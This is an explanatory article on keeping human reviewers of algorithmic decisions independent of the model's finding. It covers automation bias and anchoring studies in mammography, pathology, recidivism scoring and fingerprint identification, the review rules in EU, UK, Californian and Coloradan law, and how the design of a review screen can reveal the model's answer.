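# Independent human review of algorithmic decisions: how to keep the reviewer's judgement separate from the model's

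## Why a reviewer who sees the algorithm's answer tends to repeat it

In an independent human review of an algorithmic decision, a person judges the case on its facts, and their judgement does not depend on what the algorithm concluded. Benefit agencies use software to pick out claims that look fraudulent, hospitals use it to mark suspicious spots on scans, and prison services use it to estimate who will reoffend. A member of staff often looks at the output before anyone acts on it, and organisations hope this person will catch the software's mistakes. How often they do depends a good deal on whether they have already seen its answer when they judge the case, because people who have seen an answer tend to arrive at the same one.

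In an invented case of suspected benefit fraud, a woman receives housing support for a flat where she lives alone. The agency runs a model over its records every month. This month the model detects that her flat has used almost no electricity for ten weeks, and it outputs a score of 87 out of 100 and the label "probable non-residence". That output is the *finding*, which means anything an algorithm produces about a case, such as a flag, a score, a match or a recommended decision. The finding goes to a *reviewer*, the person who checks it and can change the outcome. If the reviewer agrees with the finding, the agency stops the payments. If she decides that the claim is sound, her decision is an *override*, and the payments continue.

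The woman spent those ten weeks in hospital, which the agency's rules allow for, and a discharge letter is attached to her file. Her case is therefore a *false flag*, a case that the algorithm marked for adverse action but should not have. The model had no access to the letter, so the review is useful only if the reviewer reads the letter and gives it proper weight.

### Automation bias and anchoring

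A reviewer who sees the algorithm's 87 and has forty more cases waiting may press "confirm" without opening the letter. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output without weighing the other evidence.

Or she may read the letter, think about it, and still get the case wrong. She started from the algorithm's score of 87, and after reading the letter she lowers her estimate to about 70, which is still above the threshold at which the agency stops payments. If she had started with the letter, she might never have gone above 20. This is *anchoring*, the pull of the first value or conclusion a person sees on their later judgement. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. Their participants spun a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Those who spun 10 guessed about 25%,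 and those who spun 65 guessed about 45%, although they had no reason to think the number on the wheel was relevant.

Some researchers treat anchoring on a machine's output as one facet of automation bias, and in practice the two can be hard to tell apart. The difference still matters when designing a review, because an instruction to read the whole file is meant for reviewers who skip the evidence and helps much less with those who read everything but adjust too little from the algorithm's answer.

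Researchers also sort the resulting mistakes by what the algorithm did. An *error of commission* is acting on a wrong output, as when the reviewer stops the woman's payments. An *error of omission* is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when another claimant forges a payslip and the official accepts it because the model gave the claimant a low score.

### What lost independence costs

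Suppose the model sends 1,000 flags to review and 10% of them, or 100, are wrong. Suppose also that a reviewer who judges each case independently misses 20% of the false flags. Then 20 false flags stand, or 2% of all flags.

Now let the same reviewer, with the same skill, accept 70% of the cases unexamined. Of the 100 false flags, 70 go straight through. She looks properly at the other 30 and misses a fifth of those, which adds 6. That makes 76 false flags left standing, or 7.6% of the total. In general, the share of flags that stand wrongly is

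*e* × [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *m*]

where *e* is the share of flags that are false, *a* is the share of cases the reviewer accepts unexamined, and *m* is the share of false flags she misses when she does look.

Without a reviewer, the figure would be 10%. The agency can still report that a person signed off every case, but the review now removes 24% of the model's errors when it could have removed 80%. Anchoring raises *m* instead of *a*. A reviewer who reads every file but misses half of the false flags because the score influenced them leaves the figure at 5%.

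This calculation assumes that the unexamined cases are no different from the rest. A sensible reviewer might accept only the obvious ones without checking, and would then let fewer wrong flags stand. The calculation also leaves out correct flags that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

### How far professionals follow a wrong finding

The starkest figures come from a study of mammograms. Radiologists grade these breast X-rays on a standard scale, BI-RADS, which helps decide whether a patient needs further tests. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

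| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the supposed AI suggested a wrong category, the very experienced readers resisted it much better than the inexperienced ones did, but they still misgraded more than half of those mammograms. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the supposed AI to a more worrying category than the image justified.

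Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the harm of a wrong suggestion with the help of a right one, and the figures don't show how the same radiologists would have graded those 12 images on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the experiment measured how radiologists respond to purported advice rather than to a tool in actual use.

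A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, also tested readers without the AI. Nine readers rated 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery), once with the AI's marks and once without. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" 63.3% of the time on their own and 23.3% of the time with the AI. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. Each percentage rests on only 30 ratings, so the last result is encouraging but weak evidence that experience protects against this bias.

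Experience seems to protect reviewers less well against errors of omission. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms alone. At least six weeks later, they examined them again with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions. In the 14 cases where the tool missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39% when they used it. Eye-tracking showed that they also made slightly fewer fixations per second on those images, 0.44 with the tool against 0.47 without it.

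Oddly, the same readers did better when the tool raised a false alarm. On the 14 healthy cases where it had done so, their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report on the full paper, describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region when working alone. Only two did so with the AI, even though it displayed three prompts. Perhaps a false prompt is easier to overrule than a missing one because it gives the reader a specific region to examine. The researchers deliberately packed the set with AI errors, 28 in 60 cases, and tested only ten readers, so the size of the drop in sensitivity is a poor guide to what happens in a clinic, though its direction is still worrying.

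### Measuring the pull of an anchor

Anchoring is easier to measure when the answer is a number. The usual yardstick is the *weight of advice*:

(final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

A pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40%, and settles on 30%. The pathologist has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, so the weight given to it is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the pathologist had ignored the AI and 1 if they had adopted its figure.

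In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the tumour cell percentage in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with a working AI model's predictions on the screen. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. Poor AI predictions had less influence on the experts' estimates, but still affected them.

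A weight near one half may be sensible rather than biased, since averaging makes sense when two estimates are independent and about equally good. The AI did help here, reducing the experts' average error from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.29 to 12.23 with it. But a person who moves halfway towards every finding also takes on about half of the model's error whenever the model is wrong. That can suit somebody who wants advice, but it works badly for an organisation that employs the person to catch the model's mistakes. Most of the confusion about "human in the loop" arrangements seems to come from wanting the reviewer both to take the model's advice and to catch its mistakes.

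Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often experts reversed their answers to agree with the AI. They treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 67 of 560 aided estimates, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected the expert's own mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 as an automation bias rate of 7%, close to the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies.

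That 7% probably understates how prone the experts were to these reversals, since the 560 include every case in which the AI was right, where no such reversal could occur. But people seldom give the same number when they estimate the same image twice, and no group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 may be ordinary variation. Time pressure did not make the reversals more frequent (there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without), but it made the errors in these cases larger, averaging 27.79 points with the countdown and 19.42 without. Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less. Experts who felt surer of their answers while using it relied on it more, which is a problem for any organisation that takes a reviewer's confidence as a sign of careful review.

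### Recidivism scores, and people who did not defer

Recidivism scores, which courts and prisons use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, can also act as anchors. In an online experiment with COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use, two groups of laypeople rated the risk of the same 40 defendants from the same facts. The experimenters lowered the scores by three points for one group, whose ratings averaged 3.88, and raised them by three points for the other, whose ratings averaged 5.96.

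But other experiments with scores of this kind have found rather little deference. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, discuss one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a program's prediction and could revise their own, but did so in only a minority of cases. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues attribute this partly to the participants knowing that the program was right just 68% of the time. Agudo and colleagues suspect that answering before seeing the program's prediction also mattered. This order reduced the effect of wrong advice in their own experiments too.

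Professionals do not always defer to algorithms in the field either. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) gives several examples. American judges regularly depart from the recommendations of risk tools, often to detain people whom the tool would have released. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a model scores reports of child abuse and neglect, staff overrode many of its errors.

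These results are mixed, but if they share a pattern, it is that people who have already formed a view tend to keep it. The pathologists were mostly reluctant to accept a suggestion that contradicted their first estimate, whether or not the suggestion was right. Deference can also be selective. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants followed the algorithm more readily when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. A reviewer who defers in this way overrides some findings and accepts others, so she looks independent in the statistics even though she lets through the errors that match her prejudices.

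### Why a low override rate proves little

The prison service of Catalonia, in Spain, has used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported that staff had contradicted it in only 3.2% of 89,638 uses. Agudo and colleagues point out that only 18% of the prisoners RisCanvi rated as high risk went on to reoffend. Given that record, staff who contradict the tool so rarely seem very likely to be rubber-stamping its ratings.

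They may well be one, but the two numbers are not enough to show it. The 3.2% covers all of the tool's ratings, while the 18% covers only the high ones. Most released prisoners do not reoffend, so a reviewer who agrees with a low rating is usually right. Even a high rating only estimates a probability, and 18% may be well above the average.

An override rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is independent. In the earlier example of 1,000 flags, the reviewer who accepted 70% of cases unexamined caught 24 false flags, so her override rate was 2.4% if she made no mistaken overrides. Suppose a fully independent reviewer at another agency has a better model, whose flags are wrong only 3% of the time. She examines all 1,000 cases and catches 24 of the 30 false flags, so on the same assumption her override rate is also 2.4%. The first agency has 76 uncaught false flags and the second has 6.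 To tell these agencies apart, somebody has to know how many overrides there *should* have been, which means establishing the truth about at least a sample of the cases.

Override counts can also miss disagreement that staff express by adjusting the algorithm's inputs. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, held focus groups that included professionals from the Catalan justice department. RisCanvi computes its score from risk items that staff fill in, and some of these professionals said that they "compensate" a higher value on one item with a lower value on another until the final score matches what they think appropriate for the person. If they then confirm the score, the records show agreement with a score that the reviewer partly chose herself. Only six of the participants worked with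 the department, so the study can't establish how common the practice is. Martínez Cristóbal is more pessimistic about RisCanvi and VioGén, the Spanish police's tool for assessing the danger to victims of domestic violence, and argues that automation bias and institutional pressure to be cautious lead staff to set their own judgement aside. The argument draws on laws, technical evaluations and official documents, which are better evidence of the pressure than of how staff handle individual cases.

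### Green's critique of oversight policies

A high override rate doesn't prove that review is good either, which is part of Green's larger argument. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that they rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can do it. He reads most of the research as suggesting that they can't do it reliably. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Automation bias persists even when people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output. Explaining an algorithm's reasoning, a popular remedy, can make people trust the algorithm more even when it is wrong.

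Green then argues that an ineffective safeguard does harm. It lets an agency adopt a tool that nobody would trust to decide alone, and defend it by saying that a human makes the final decision. When the tool goes wrong, a front-line employee who had no say in its design gets the blame. In his view, asking people to override the algorithm more often does not help, because they so often override it in the wrong cases, and an agency whose algorithm needs constant correction should improve it or stop using it.

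This seems too sweeping as a verdict on human review in general. The Allegheny staff, whom Green cites, did catch errors, and the pathologists were more accurate with the AI than without it. The police officers and judges in his evidence saw the algorithm's output before deciding, so their record counts mainly against the usual arrangement, in which the reviewer sees the finding first, and less against reviews that run in another order. Green's argument about the burden of proof is harder to answer. He would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before it adopts the algorithm.

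## What the law requires of a human reviewer

The main European, British and American rules on human review require an organisation to give its reviewers the power to change the outcome, and usually to make sure that they look at the evidence. A few also try to stop reviewers from simply following the model. None goes as far as Green's demand that organisations show their reviewers catch errors. The rules bind the organisations that build or use the algorithm, and the reviewer's own liability is a separate matter.

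The law covers human involvement both before and after a decision. If a person's involvement beforehand is too limited, the law treats the decision as fully automated. Some rules also let the affected person ask for someone to review a decision afterwards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, says a review must meet similar conditions at either point, but it expects human intervention after a fully automated decision only on a case-by-case basis.

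To see how much these rules demand, suppose a reviewer at the benefit agency has full authority to override the model. She opens the case of the woman who was in hospital and reads the model's rationale that ten weeks of almost no electricity use suggest an empty flat. After 40 seconds, she clicks "confirm" without opening the discharge letter.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's housing support has such an effect. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must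 let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

The word "solely" matters because an agency could try to avoid Article 22 by having someone approve the findings without examining them. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated if a person routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result. To count as human involvement, the review must be carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who should consider all the relevant data.

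Read with these guidelines, Article 22 requires the reviewer to have authority and information, but it sets no minimum time for the review. It requires only a little independence, because the reviewer must have some real influence but may see the finding before anything else in the file. The guidelines are only the regulators' interpretation, which courts need not follow.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 to a step before the final decision. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap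 in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. An employee's formal power to grant the loan anyway would presumably have made little difference. But the Court gave no figure for how strongly a decision can draw on a score before it draws too strongly. Outcomes that nearly always match the score can reflect either deference or a good model, as with the two agencies that both had an override rate of 2.4%. The ruling also concerned a score that one company passed to another. It's less clear whether the ruling covers a score that an agency computes for its own staff to use, although the guidelines on routine agreement lead to much the same result.

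### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. A French human rights association had complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated on the case. Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*, which quotes the Dutch authority's statement, reports that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them when low ratings persisted. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

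Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber would appeal. The company called the fine disproportionate and said that its policies include human reviews. The appeal may therefore depend on what those reviews involved and when they took place.

How the authority treated temporary deactivations matters most for the design of a review. It counted them as decisions and pointed out that drivers lost their Uber income while deactivated. If that reasoning is upheld on appeal, an agency that stops payments as soon as the model flags a claim has already made a fully automated decision, even if a person carefully reviews the claim a week later. The EU's Digital Services Act has a narrower rule, which bars online platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone.

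### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits. The company that builds such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in a given case. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

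The law therefore explicitly requires that reviewers have authority and information. It covers time only under the vague word "support", and it addresses independence only through reviewers' awareness of automation bias. Awareness seems a weak remedy, given Green's evidence that this bias persists despite training and explicit warnings.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with an exception for some police and border uses. The two people work independently of each other, but both may see the system's match before they examine the images, which can bias them both towards accepting it.

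These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as benefits, credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### The United Kingdom's test of "meaningful" involvement

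Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation may often take such a decision, but under tighter conditions if it uses health data or other sensitive information. It must tell the person about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

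A British agency with a token reviewer may therefore be acting lawfully, provided it admits that the decision is automated and supplies the safeguards. Describing the decision as human and omitting the safeguards is riskier. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO's draft guidance also says that an organisation should apply the safeguards to all decisions if it cannot reliably tell which ones affect people significantly.

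Article 22A does not define "meaningful". It says only that anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, and Burges Salmon (2026) gives 29 May as the closing date for comments. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the draft will replace the previous guidance once it is finalised, so an organisation should check whether that has happened. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice.

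Under an earlier ICO position, summarised in Data Protection Report (2019), reviewers need the authority to override the system and the confidence that nobody will penalise them for doing so. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. This is a sensible test because reviewers don't fail it by agreement alone, which may only reflect a good model. The ICO's (2026) impact assessment for the draft guidance cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

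### California's bill on dismissals

California's SB 947 covers a narrower set of decisions. According to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the bill would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. When a system assists in such a decision, a human would have to verify its output. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written while the bill was awaiting the governor's signature, says these duties would begin on 1 July 2027 if he signed it.

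To verify a model's output, a reviewer mainly needs other information to compare it with. A manager checking a poor productivity score, for example, needs evidence such as the work itself or an account from the worker's supervisor. This evidence gives the decision some independent support, but the manager may still read the score first and then look for evidence that fits it.

### Colorado's Act and draft rules

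Colorado has the most detailed requirements. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lets a person request "meaningful human review" after an automated system has materially influenced an important decision against them. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers fields such as housing, employment and credit. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and the training to review it. She must consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and have enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it. The Act also requires that she "does not default to the system output".

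The last of these statutory phrases comes closest to requiring independence, but it targets automation bias. A reviewer who reads the whole file and then adjusts too little from a score of 87 hasn't defaulted to that score, at least in the ordinary sense.

The right also has large gaps. An organisation owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the Act excludes technologies used for fraud prevention. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that, according to the state's Department of Law, the Act does not apply to state and local governments. Either exclusion could allow a public agency in Colorado to stop the woman's housing support without owing her this review. A private landlord who refused her a lease because of a tenant-screening score would generally owe her one.

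In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law proposed its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which call for an "independent reviewer", meaning one who is independent of other people. Whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Managers may not steer the reviewer, who must also be protected from retaliation. The organisation must reply within 45 days, give reasons specific to the evidence, and keep records that include timestamps.

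The August draft also banned automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review. Taken literally, this might have stopped an organisation from showing the reviewer the score, which would be hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement that she understand how the system produced it. The Department published a revised draft on 6 October. According to Mondaq, this version bars the technology from performing the review but allows simpler tools to summarise, translate or organise the file. Showing the reviewer the original score now seems to be allowed.

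In one of the August examples, by contrast, the draft treats a review as sufficient even though the reviewer never examines the underlying evidence. A shop's system refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer requests a review. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal. That may be reasonable for a simple cut-off, but it fits poorly with the Act's requirement that the reviewer consider primary evidence. It would also be a poor model for a case like the woman's, where the system worked as designed and still got the answer wrong. The draft also treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, although a careless reviewer can just as easily reverse a correct decision.

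The October draft also presumes that a score or recommendation materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision is consistent with it. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) gives the example of a promotion tool that scores candidates. The presumption applies even if the manager also interviews everyone and reads their files. California's privacy regulations, by contrast, exclude systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review, as ZwillGen explains.

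An employer in Colorado can rebut the presumption by showing that the output was only a minor factor. Relevant evidence includes whether the decision-maker consulted the output and whether they independently analysed substantial primary evidence. Business groups want a narrower presumption and more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the duties should begin at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The Department had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. It held its hearing on 26 October and must adopt the required rules by 1 January 2027. A pending lawsuit involving the AI company xAI could affect enforcement.

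### Testing the 40-second confirmation

The reviewer who clicked "confirm" after 40 seconds had the authority to override, so she meets that part of every rule. The table applies the rest of each rule to her click as if the rule covered her case.

| Rule | Information the reviewer needs | Independence from the output | Confirmation after 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, with the European guidelines | All relevant data | Real influence on the result | Fails if this is the routine |
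| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | Awareness of automation bias | Unclear |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A, with the ICO's earlier position | Enough for a genuine assessment | No routine agreement without assessment | Probably fails if this is the routine |
| California's SB 947 | Something to verify the output against | The output cannot be the sole basis | Very likely fails |
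| Colorado's Act | Primary evidence, and the output's limits and main factors | No defaulting to the output | Fails |

She fails Colorado's definition most clearly, because she didn't consider the discharge letter, which was available primary evidence. She would also struggle to give reasons specific to the evidence, as the August draft would require. However, the Act doesn't make an organisation review a decision before it takes effect, so she would fail only if she had clicked in response to a request for review. In California, the model's rationale could hardly corroborate a finding that it only restates.

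The European position depends more on the reviewer's usual practice. One hasty confirmation among hundreds of careful reviews is a bad review, but it may not make the agency's process solely automated. If the reviewer handles most files this way, the agency would find it hard to argue under the guidelines that its process isn't solely automated, and the SCHUFA ruling strengthens the case against it. The UK test probably leads to the same answer, though the word "meaningful" gives a court more discretion.

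Article 14 leaves the most doubt. A builder would meet most of its duties with a system that warns users about automation bias, displays its limits and has a working override button, even if the reviewer accepts every output without examining the case. The agency might breach Article 26 if it gave the reviewer too many cases to examine, but that article doesn't specify how much support is enough.

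None of the European, British or Colorado rules sets a minimum review time, so the 40 seconds alone don't establish whether the review complied. A reviewer can read a one-page file in 40 seconds, but not a long one. The duty to consider the evidence therefore indirectly requires enough time to read it, and timestamps could help show whether the reviewer had that time.

An organisation that wants one design to satisfy all these rules should therefore hold back the adverse action until a trained person with real power to change it has read the underlying evidence. That person also needs to know what the model can't take into account, such as a stay in hospital, and should write down reasons that refer to the file. When somebody challenges the result, a different person should do the second review.

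### Whether any rule requires a blind judgement

The law deals fairly directly with automation bias but barely addresses anchoring. None of the rules in the table requires a *blind first judgement*, one that the reviewer records before seeing the algorithm's finding. Suppose the reviewer had opened the letter, read it with care, lowered her estimate from 87 to 70 and stopped the payments anyway. She would have had authority, information and enough time, and she would not have accepted the output automatically. Her review would probably satisfy every rule, even though the score had determined the outcome.

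The rules also allow a blind first judgement, in which the reviewer assesses the case before seeing the model's output. Colorado's Act and the AI Act both expect her to understand that output, so it can't be kept from her permanently, but neither specifies when she must see it. Colorado's October draft even gives a reason to show her the file first, because a judgement recorded before the score appears would be good evidence that the decision-maker analysed the case independently. The evidence would be weaker if the model had already chosen which documents went into the file, since the presumption also covers outputs that screen the information a decision-maker sees.

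## Choosing what the reviewer is shown

Asking the reviewer to judge the file before she sees the score helps only if the file doesn't reveal the score. An agency could hide the score of 87 and still show her a red banner, a paragraph about an empty flat and a "confirm" button that is already selected. These are all *framing*, meaning anything in the presentation of a case that reveals what the algorithm concluded. A designer has to decide whether to withhold each piece of framing, delay it, or replace it with the source material behind it.

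### How a finding leaks into the file

| Channel | What the designer can do | What the reviewer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Delay it, along with any colour or badge that depends on it | A quick sense of how strongly the model suspects the case |
| Label | Replace it with a neutral question | The model's answer to that question |
| Written rationale | Delay it, and show the records it refers to | A pointer to the pages that may matter |
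| Highlighted passages | Show the same pages unmarked | Speed, especially in a long file |
| Ranking | Shuffle the items or use a fixed order | The help of a ranking that is often right |
| Default button | Withhold it by leaving every option unselected | One click per case |
| Summary written by the model | Replace it with an index of the documents | A quick overview |

Delaying an item means holding it back until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement.

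A score can affect how the evidence looks to a reviewer. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a perpetrator's face with candidate faces that a recognition system had supposedly found. They thought a candidate looked more like the perpetrator when told that the system had given that face a higher similarity score, although the scores were random. All the candidates were innocent, but 74% of participants in this task identified one of them as the perpetrator. That figure doesn't show how many of the mistakes were caused by the scores, but the scores' effect on perceived likeness is a good reason not to show them to anyone comparing images.

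Labels are harder to remove because they combine the question the reviewer has to consider with the model's answer, which she doesn't need yet. The designer can replace "Probable non-residence" with the question "Was the claimant entitled to support for this flat between 3 March and 12 May?"

Highlighting also affects how the reviewer reads unmarked material. In a study by Taib and colleagues, breast-screening readers caught far fewer cancers when the AI tool had failed to mark them. A fraud reviewer whose screen highlights three paragraphs about electricity may likewise skim the unmarked hospital letter.

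### The order of fingerprint candidates

Police use automated fingerprint identification systems to compare a mark from a crime scene with a large database of known prints. The software returns a list of candidates, with the most similar first, and a human examiner decides whether any match. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested whether the order of the list affects that decision.

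The researchers gave 23 qualified examiners 160 marks of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. Most lists contained no match, as in ordinary casework. In the others, the researchers placed the true match first, near the top, near the bottom or last. Different examiners received different versions of the list for the same mark. They had to judge every candidate and believed they were doing routine work. They made 55,200 comparisons, of which 1,832 involved a true match.

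The examiners missed 502 of the true matches, or 27.4%, by ruling them out or calling them inconclusive. The position of the match had no clear overall effect on this rate, which was 26.2% when the match came first and 26.3% when it came last. But examiners spent longer on a match when it came first. Quick comparisons were wrong more often, and position mattered most in these, with examiners missing more matches that were lower on the list. Dror and Wertheim caution that the link between speed and error is a correlation.

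The examiners also made 49 false identifications, in which they matched a mark to the wrong print. These clustered in the first two positions on the list. In 37 of the 49, the examiner had declared more than one match on the same list, which can't be correct and may have been a misclick. The other 12 still clustered near the top.

This clustering is weaker evidence than it seems, because software that ranks by similarity tends to put the most confusing wrong prints at the top. Dror and Wertheim reply that examiners made such errors even when the true match was further down the same list. Their reply is not fully conclusive, because an examiner who fails to recognise the true match may choose the next most similar print. In the 20-candidate lists that contained a match, all four false identifications were also among the possible slips.

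In two further experiments, the researchers changed the scores as well as the order. Spreading the scores further apart had no clear overall effect on missed matches, and the researchers concluded that rank influences examiners more than scores do. This fits poorly with the facial recognition result, but the experiments used different tasks and participants. The fingerprint researchers also changed the range of the scores instead of assigning them at random.

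Dror and Wertheim point out that shuffling the candidates would be simple, but they stop short of recommending it because a good ranking might help examiners more than it biases them. Shuffling a short list seems worth the small disadvantage if the examiner has to compare every candidate anyway. With a list of several hundred, an examiner without the ranking might run out of time before reaching the match.

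### The Brandon Mayfield misidentification

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and the FBI ran it through its database. The search returned a list of candidates that included Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner declared a match, and two colleagues who knew his conclusion agreed with it. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, according to *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General. On 19 May the Spanish police reported that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield went free the next day.

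The FBI had also convened an international panel of fingerprint experts, who concluded that knowledge of the first result had "tainted" the two later examinations. They recommended blind verification, in which the verifier doesn't know the earlier conclusion. The inquiry was more cautious in its *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*. It treated the verifiers' lack of independence as a possible cause of future errors but did not find enough evidence that it had caused this one. Little evidence was available because the official verifier declined to be interviewed and FBI policy had not required him to write down his reasons.

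The prints were also unusually alike. Ten features of the mark roughly matched both men's fingers, and an expert chosen by Mayfield's lawyers agreed with the FBI. He knew the FBI's conclusion too, so we can't tell how much the resemblance influenced him and how much the earlier result did.

Knowing an earlier result can make a verifier more cautious rather than push them towards that result. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, gave some fingerprint experts conclusions that supposedly came from an internationally recognised colleague. These experts reached fewer definite conclusions, and fewer wrong ones, than experts who weren't shown a colleague's conclusions. The extra caution may be welcome, but it still means their judgement depended on more than the prints.

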